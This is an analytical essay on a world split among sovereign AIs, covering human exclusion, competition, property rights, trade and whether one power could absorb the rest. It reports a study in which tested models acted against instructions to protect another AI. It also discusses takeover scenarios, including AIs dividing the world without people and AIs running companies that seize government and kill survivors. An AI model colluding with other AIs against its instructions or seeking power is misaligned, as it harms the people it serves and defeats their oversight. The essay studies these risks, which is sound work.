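Sovereign AIs might divide up the world among themselves and leave people out. They could negotiate thousands of times while a human government was drafting its first proposal, and each AI would gain less from a deal if people got a share too. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* make such a bargain. There is a little evidence that AIs might take each other's side. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested, from several developers, acted against their instructions in order to protect another AI, though doing this in a test is still far from dividing up the world with that AI.

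The colonial division of Africa shows that peace among powerful states does not necessarily protect weaker societies. In 1884 and 1885, delegates from 14 states met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory. No African ruler took part. Between 1871 and 1914, Europe's great powers fought no wars against each other and conquered nearly all of Africa.

One reader disagreed with Ruthenis, arguing that colonisers often fought each other and that native peoples' choice of allies affected how they fared. The reader cited the Cherokee, who did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. But by 1838, when the United States forced most of the remaining Cherokee out of their homeland, the Cherokee had no rival European power nearby to turn to.

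Ethiopia did better than either. In 1889 its emperor, Menelik II, signed a treaty with Italy. The Amharic text allowed him to use Italy as a go-between in foreign affairs, but the Italian text required him to, and Italy claimed Ethiopia as a protectorate on that basis. Menelik rejected the claim, bought rifles from several European countries, and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. He could exploit Europe's rivalries because he had about 100,000 soldiers. People would also need some strength of their own to exploit rivalries among sovereign AIs, and they might find it much harder to notice a deceptive treaty written by an AI.

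The same reader expected AIs that partly cared about people to form a coalition around that concern, much as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. This is possible, but it depends on how many strong AIs would care about people.

### Harm without a hostile AI

Competition could harm people even if no AI intended to. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes an automated economy much like Scott Alexander's, in which companies replace their workers to keep up with competitors and trade mostly with each other. People get plenty of cheap goods, so courts can't easily find that anyone was harmed. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. By the time people understand that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the factories too much to shut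 them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

Critch tells the story several times with different details. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but the ending is the same. In the fastest version, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories, then avoid a war by agreeing to divide it into three sectors, but people still die out. Critch argues that fixing one company or one AI wouldn't help much, since competition would push another into its place. His story resembles gradual disempowerment, but he carries it through to extinction.

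A good objection is that an aligned company could produce as efficiently as its rivals and then spend the profits on its owners. The disagreement is about how much caring for people would slow an AI's growth. Suppose one AI reinvests everything and doubles its resources every year, while another starts at the same size but grows a tenth more slowly because it spends part of its income on people. After ten years the second AI has doubled nine times instead of ten, so it is half the size of the first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even aligned AIs may lose influence this way if they don't put power first.

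The burden could shrink quickly, however, if people wanted a fixed standard of living rather than a fixed share of income. A great power that gave 400 million people $20,000 each would spend $8 trillion a year, or 40 percent of an output of $20 trillion. After output had doubled ten times, the same spending would be about 0.04 percent. On these invented figures, people would be in the most danger at the beginning, when the AIs are poorest and most tempted to neglect them.

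People would need land and breathable air as well as money. A friendly AI with 400 million people could feed them but couldn't keep out a neighbour's pollution, so its people would depend on an environmental treaty among all the powers.

### Law, property and trade

Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about AIs' values and more about their laws. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares people in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want a country that respects their property. He expects people to live comfortably on their savings if robots use the same law with people as among themselves.

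In his essay *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would respect human property even if they could take it, because each would fear being the next victim. He gives the example of Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the law and take it, but Assadi argues that this would make everyone else's property less secure and discourage work and investment. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he recommends giving AIs property rights so that they come to rely on the same system as people.

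But governments have often robbed one group while protecting everyone else. The United States took the Cherokee's land without making white Americans feel that their own farms were unsafe. AIs could distinguish themselves from people even more clearly. Assadi's argument is stronger if AIs expect newer models to overtake them, because an old AI might then want a rule that protects anyone who becomes obsolete. The argument is weaker for sovereign AIs than for AIs within one country, because sovereign AIs would have no common court to enforce property rights.

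Salib and Goldstein (2026, *Virginia Law Review*) propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. They think people and AIs may otherwise be caught in a prisoner's dilemma and attack each other. Many small trades would give both sides a reason to keep the peace, because each could expect to gain from later trades. Granting these rights seems more useful before AIs become sovereign than afterwards, when they wouldn't need anyone to grant them. Early trade could still establish habits and institutions that the AIs later found worth keeping.

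Trade might protect people even from an AI that no government could punish. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that cares nothing for people but wants what they produce. Suppose it can steal 100 from them this year, after which many of them flee to a rival AI and it gets only 20 a year. If it takes less, they stay, and it collects 60 every year. Let *δ* be the value it gives to next year's income compared with this year's. It holds back if:

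*δ*(100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 60

This is true whenever *δ* is at least 0.5. An AI with backups could expect to exist for a very long time, so Thompson expects it to be patient enough. If people couldn't leave, it would still have a reason to tax them instead of robbing them, because people who lose everything produce less. If an AI had only one chance to rob them, people could produce just enough to live on and demand payment in advance for anything more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave.

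These results require people to produce something worth more than the resources they use. Horses once met this condition, but tractors and lorries came to do the same work without needing pasture, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which something similar happens to people. Two AIs built to run companies take over the government. They keep the survivors of a war comfortable and entertained while building enough robots to run the economy without people, and then kill the survivors.

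People who want to leave also need somewhere to go. Thompson notes that AIs could collude to stop them, but even without colluding, AIs might decline to admit more people. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss refugees from Nazi Germany, most of them Jews, and hardly any of the countries offered to take many more.

### What people might keep

How people fared might also depend on whether their AI grew out of a state or a company. The comparison in the table is inferred from how states and companies treat people today, since nobody has lived under a sovereign AI.

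| Group | What they might keep | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens of a state whose AI inherited its constitution | Legal rights, public services, perhaps a vote | The AI reinterprets the constitution or ignores it |
| Shareholders of a company whose AI became sovereign | Dividends and a claim on its wealth | No court can make the AI pay |
| The company's customers | Good service while rivals compete for them | The AI no longer needs their money |
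| People with no such tie | Their own governments, and whatever they can trade | The AIs agree to divide their land |

Citizens probably have the best position, because a constitution promises them rights whether or not they are useful. An AI that a government had trained to uphold the law might continue to do so after ministers lost the power to overrule it. But a constitution's protection depends on whoever applies it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, and Stalin's police shot hundreds of thousands of people over the next two years. Citizenship would also exclude most of the world, since if the only such AIs came from the United States and China, those countries' citizens would be about a fifth of humanity. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo argued for democratic processes to decide what values such AIs should have, because a handful of them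 could end up controlling armies and the information people see.

A company's AI might honour its shareholders' claim because of its training. A reader replying to *On Owning Galaxies* thought an AI might well follow its company's written specification in the spirit the company intended, without sharing its wealth with everyone. That could make shareholders immensely rich and leave everyone else with nothing. The East India Company is a discouraging precedent for the people a company rules. When Parliament ended the company's trade in 1833, it guaranteed the shareholders a dividend of 10.5 percent a year, and Indian taxpayers paid for it. Unlike those shareholders, the owners of a sovereign AI's shares would have no state to protect their claim.

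An AI that had seized power for itself might recognise neither citizens nor shareholders, so everyone under it would be in the same position as people who are neither. In the illustration with 24 powers, about six billion people live in ordinary states outside the AIs' rule. Their safety might depend on rivalry between neighbouring powers. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British Burma and French Indochina partly because Britain and France both found it useful to have a country between them, though it had to give up large territories to both.

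## Would such a world last, or would one power absorb the others?

A world of sovereign AIs could end without a war if one power grew until the others no longer mattered. Tom Davidson considers this possibility for countries in the same Forethought essay as his calculation about a single company. In his scenario, the leading country attacks nobody and breaks no international rules. He calls his conclusions speculative, and he leaves out the chance that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

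### Growing without conquering

Economies today grow roughly exponentially. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both keep growing at the same rate, it always will be. Davidson expects AGI to change this, although he notes that most economists don't expect it to speed up growth much. A country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output and pay for still more workers, so the growth rate itself would keep rising. He illustrates this with the formula:

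*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start, *t* is the time in years, and *k* measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Suppose *k* is 0.001 and two economies start at 25 and 20. After 36 years they have reached:

25 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 250

20 ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 71

The larger economy's lead, which began at 1.25 to 1, has grown to 3.5 to 1, and three years later it is 11 to 1. In year 40 the formula makes the larger economy infinite, so the formula can apply only until growth runs into physical limits. Davidson thinks one country could leave the rest far behind only if output doubled every couple of years, and that with the best possible technology it might double in weeks.

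Davidson considers four objections, beginning with trade. If countries trade freely, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stood alone against a bloc of all other countries, the same formula would take it from 25 to 33 in ten years and the bloc from 75 to 300. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

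The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. But a country with more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half after it, and if its economy were doubling every few weeks, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

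Davidson finds the third objection, copying, fairly convincing. Inventing something is much harder than imitating it, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single graph made it easier for competitors to build similar systems. Robots and chips would be hard to keep secret too, since a buyer can take them apart. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. They would compete, for example, to help a German manufacturer build advanced robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made the United States richer. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power, or a bloc of democracies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries, might do so.

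This objection is weaker for sovereign AIs. A government has to restrain companies that profit from selling abroad, but a unified AI would contain no such companies and could decide not to sell. It would still give up the gains from that trade.

The last objection is that outgrowing the others would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Among 24 equal AIs, repeated majorities would reduce the number to 13, then 7, 4, 3 and finally 2. An AI that expected to be in the minority in a later round would have a reason to oppose the first. Davidson doubts that this would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a country, since its government can prevent its regions from breaking away. A bloc of AIs would have no government above it, and its members might share no ideology, so the precedent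 should worry them more than it would worry the people of a country such as the United States. They could still go ahead if they found a way to bind themselves not to repeat it.

Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about copying. He argued that people reverse-engineer products at human speed, so if the leader's technology were advancing a hundred times faster than usual, a copy would be obsolete before it was finished. Spying would also get harder, because no human employee would know the secrets. Kokotajlo thought a lead of years would certainly be enough for even a small country to outgrow the rest of the world, and a lead of months might be. At a hundred times the normal pace, six months would bring 50 years of progress, and an army from 1940 would have had little chance against one from 1990.

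Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, so they could copy faster. He conceded that AI six months behind might still copy too slowly, but he expected the followers to get nearly equal AI once better software stopped bringing quick gains. If building up industry took several more years, they would have time to catch up. A company like ASML could also refuse the leader's terms and wait six months for a second customer. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast robots can build factories. Kokotajlo also assumed that nobody would attack or blockade the leader, but in a world of armed AIs, someone might well do both.

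### Who gets the sun?

A power could also pull ahead by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a power that could collect the rest would have far more energy than all the others had on Earth. Davidson thinks this could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose one country has 90 percent of world output because its technology is better. Its lead will shrink when technology stops improving and the others catch up. But if it has taken 90 percent of the solar system by then, catching up won't help them much.

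He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take nearly everything or only 60 percent. The answer depends largely on how a power's head start compares with the time its machines take to double in number. Suppose two powers send out machines that collect sunlight and build copies of themselves, and one starts a year earlier. If the machines double every year, the first power always has twice as many and ends up with two thirds of the sunlight. If they double every month, it has 4,096 (2¹²) times as many, and the second power gets almost nothing.

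The others might see this coming and threaten war before the machines had spread. Law offers less protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space but doesn't clearly forbid using the resources there, and a 2015 American law lets companies own what they mine.

### From half a million villages to 193 states

The number of independent political units has fallen greatly over the long run. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, in *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, estimated that there were about half a million around 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and counted 193 in 2005. The early figure is very rough, but no plausible correction would reverse the trend.

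Carneiro explained it by war and geography. He had lived among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose farming was more productive than the Inca's. Yet their village of about 145 people governed itself, while the Inca ruled some ten million. In the Amazon, a defeated village could move and clear another patch of forest. On the coast of Peru, deserts, mountains and the sea surrounded each fertile valley, so the losers had to stay and obey. Villages that won wars grew into chiefdoms, which grew into states in the same way.

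A simple count of states gives Tuvalu the same weight as China, so political scientist Rein Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* uses the effective number of states, which gives large states more weight. By area, this number fell from nearly a million to 24 over 5,000 years, which amounts to halving about every 330 years. By population, it fell from about a thousand to 15.

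In 1997, Taagepera projected a single world state around the year 4000. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) put the date at about 3700 by area, 5000 by population, and 4600 when they combined several measures. They warn that these are projections, not predictions, and that the number of states has often changed completely within a single century. If AI made history run a hundred times faster, the roughly 1,700 years left on the area trend would become 17. But treaties, loyalties and wars might not all speed up together, so that figure is a poor guide to when such a state would appear.

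Since 1945 the number of independent states has risen, as colonial empires and then the Soviet Union broke up. *Changes and Cycles in the Scale of Settlements and Polities* argues that this partly hides the longer trend, and points out that each leading power has been larger than the last, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans. Widdowson, in *Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution*, suggests that societies split while there is empty land to move into and merge once it is full. That fits the Amazon and Peru, but the empires of the twentieth century broke up when the planet was already full.

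Large states have also been fragile. In Taagepera's data, the median one stayed above half its greatest size for only about 130 years. One reason, according to Carneiro, is that conquerors sometimes left local rulers in office. The chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, did this with the neighbours it conquered because it was convenient, and by 1560 one of those chiefs had stopped paying tribute. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when the English arrived, instead replaced the local chiefs with his brothers and sons.

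A conquering AI could go further and put a copy of itself in charge of every captured data centre. Relatives are not always loyal. Charlemagne's grandsons fought each other and divided his empire in 843. Nobody knows whether copies would be more loyal, but if they were, an AI's empire might last much longer than any human one. In that case, the past 5,000 years would be a poor guide to how empires break up, though still a fair guide to how powers absorb each other.

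### Is a world state inevitable?

Carneiro expected political unification to take hundreds or thousands of years. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt guessed that it would take less than a hundred. He defines a world state as a common authority with the only legitimate right to use organised violence. Such a state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, and even rely on their armies to enforce its decisions.

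Wendt thinks two forces push the world in this direction. States without a common authority keep developing more destructive weapons, which makes war harder to bear. People and groups also want others to recognise them as having rights, and will fight if others don't. He describes five stages and thinks each of the first four has a weakness that leads to the next.

| Stage | How states treat each other | Why it doesn't last |
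|---|---|---|
| System of states | As enemies without rights | Some conquer others, and equals wear each other out |
| Society of states | As rivals with a right to exist, who still fight limited wars | Wars get costlier and citizens object to dying in them |
| World society | They settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | Each defends all the others | Any member can leave and rearm |
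| World state | A common authority enforces everyone's rights | Wendt expects it to last |

Progress could reverse for a time. A conqueror might even unite the world early, but if it denied its subjects recognition, they would eventually break away and the process would begin again. China is a partial example. The state of Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BC, and rebels overthrew its harsh government within 15 years. But the next dynasty soon reunited most of the country, so a conqueror's fall need not restore the old states.

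Few scholars go as far as Wendt, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls him something of an outlier. Vaughan Shannon objected in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) that a world state is possible but not inevitable, because people can choose otherwise. He also thought Wendt had abandoned his own earlier view that anarchy has no fixed effect. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Deudney also thinks a world government is possible, but he thinks states might put up with anarchy until it ends in a nuclear war.

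Wendt himself also raised the objection that two states deterred by mutual assured destruction may prefer a stand-off to giving up their independence. He answered that dangerous weapons would spread to small states and groups until even the great powers felt unsafe. North Korea has since built nuclear weapons, as his argument would suggest, but the great powers have not moved closer to giving up their sovereignty.

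Wendt's theory of recognition would give less reason to expect a voluntary union among sovereign AIs than among states, because an AI might not care whether its neighbours respected it. The theory would also give less reason to expect one AI's empire to fall apart, because a conqueror that replaced its victims with copies of itself would leave no resentful subjects to rebel.

### What could keep several powers apart?

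Coalitions against the strongest power are the usual protection, but they protect some members better than others. *Agent Models of Political Interactions* (Engle, 2008) describes this in the board game Risk. Whenever one player gets ahead, the others unite against it, then against the next leader. Weak players still drop out, so each new coalition has fewer members. Europe's balance of power had a similar defect. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept roughly level with each other partly by dividing up Poland, which ceased to exist as a state in 1795. In a world of 24 sovereign AIs, coalitions might preserve the four great powers for a long time and do little for the clients.

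Weapons that survive a first strike can protect a weaker power even after a neighbour has outgrown it. South Korea's economy is now dozens of times the size of North Korea's, but the line between them has hardly moved since 1953. Davidson's argument shows how a country could become rich enough to dominate the world, but not how it would absorb the others. However, a power a thousand times richer than another might be able to build a defence against every missile the weaker one had.

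Deterrence also has to keep working. The novelist Martin Amis, whom the 2008 essay quotes, complained that it "can't last out the necessary timespan", by which he meant until the death of the sun. If the chance of failure is 1 percent a year, deterrence has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 10,000.

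Distance might give more protection if powers spread beyond the solar system. Within it, no planet is more than a few hours away by radio. The nearest star is over four light years away, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than 40 years to get there. An attacker would set out with information four years old, and its target would have four more decades to grow before it arrived. Space would then resemble Carneiro's Amazon more than his Peruvian valleys, since a threatened power could move on. Distance would also make it harder for a single power to hold together, because its distant parts could not consult each other before acting. But this protection would come late, and a power that had already taken the whole solar system could decide who left.

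Powers could also agree to limit their growth. In 1922 Britain, the United States and Japan fixed the relative size of their battleship fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its share and announced its withdrawal in 1934. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, never took effect. The Soviet Union didn't trust it, and according to the 2008 essay, the Americans who drafted it quietly expected it to fail.

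The AIs would need an agreement covering the sources of their strength, probably including chips, energy and sunlight in space. A cap on each power's total resources would be safer than a cap on its yearly growth, because small differences in growth compound. A power that grew 1 percentage point a year faster than an equal neighbour would be about twice its size after 70 years. Davidson's point about precedent gives members a reason to keep such an agreement, since each might be left behind in the next round.

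### Three ways it could end

A world of several powers could end in conquest or voluntary merger. It could also settle into a permanent division, in which the powers remain but stop competing.

| | What it needs | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | A lead large enough to overcome the others' weapons, and a way to hold what it takes | An early coalition, or a retaliatory force that the leader can't disarm |
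| Voluntary merger | Terms that each power prefers to independence, and proof that the others will keep them | Hidden reserves, or AIs that refuse to end their separate existence |
| Permanent division | Shares that stay fixed, a rule for new resources, and no newcomers | Unequal growth, an accident, or a change in one power's goals |

Conquest includes cases where the weaker powers surrender without a fight because they know they would lose. It succeeds only if the others react too slowly or distrust each other too much to stop it. Qin's rivals formed coalitions against it several times, but Qin bribed their ministers and bought off members one at a time. A leading AI could make similar offers to its neighbours, and each would have to decide whether a separate deal would still protect it once the rest had fallen.

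Voluntary merger has historically been rarer. Carneiro said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. In *Is Political Evolution Over?*, Graber (2015) noted that the average size of nations grew only modestly in the twentieth century despite many wars. He considered two possibilities, that growth will resume by force or that states have begun to unite by consent, through the League of Nations and the United Nations. He found that membership of such bodies rose with population density, but he had only 11 data points, and states that join the United Nations keep their armies.

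States have sometimes given up sovereignty without being conquered. Scotland's parliament voted for union with England in 1707, when the country was short of money after a failed colony in Panama, and England paid about £400,000 as part of the deal. Texas joined the United States in 1845 after nine years of independence. Members of the European Union have given up some of their sovereignty, though they keep control of their armies. In each case at least one side was weak, frightened or tired of war. Some unions also fail quickly. Egypt and Syria merged in 1958, and Syria left three years later because Egyptians were running it.

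AIs might find merger easier than states do, since two of them could build a successor that pursued both their goals and had no separate member that could break away, as Syria did. Fear of a stronger neighbour could start the mergers, as Wendt expects among small states. In the earlier illustration, the 20 lesser powers together own 30 percent of the world's chips, while each great power owns 17.5 percent. If all 20 merged, they would be the strongest power, which would give two of the great powers a reason to merge and hold 35 percent. A few more mergers could leave two blocs. A merger between those two would be the hardest to explain, because they would fear each other and have no common enemy. They might still merge to avoid a war or an endless arms race.

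Besides keeping the peace, a permanent division among AIs would have to include every power that might matter later, or stop new ones from arising. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Atlantic that divided the lands they expected to discover, but France, England and the Netherlands had not signed the agreement and ignored it as soon as they had the ships. A division among AIs would be easiest to keep once the powers had divided the resources within reach and technology had stopped improving, since no invention could then upset the balance.

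The members' goals would also have to stay much the same. States change their aims when rulers die or voters lose patience. An AI could avoid both, but it might change its own goals by retraining itself. To prevent that, the powers would have to inspect each other's goals indefinitely and punish any power whose goals changed. If they did this well enough, they would together be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though each still had its own territory and name.
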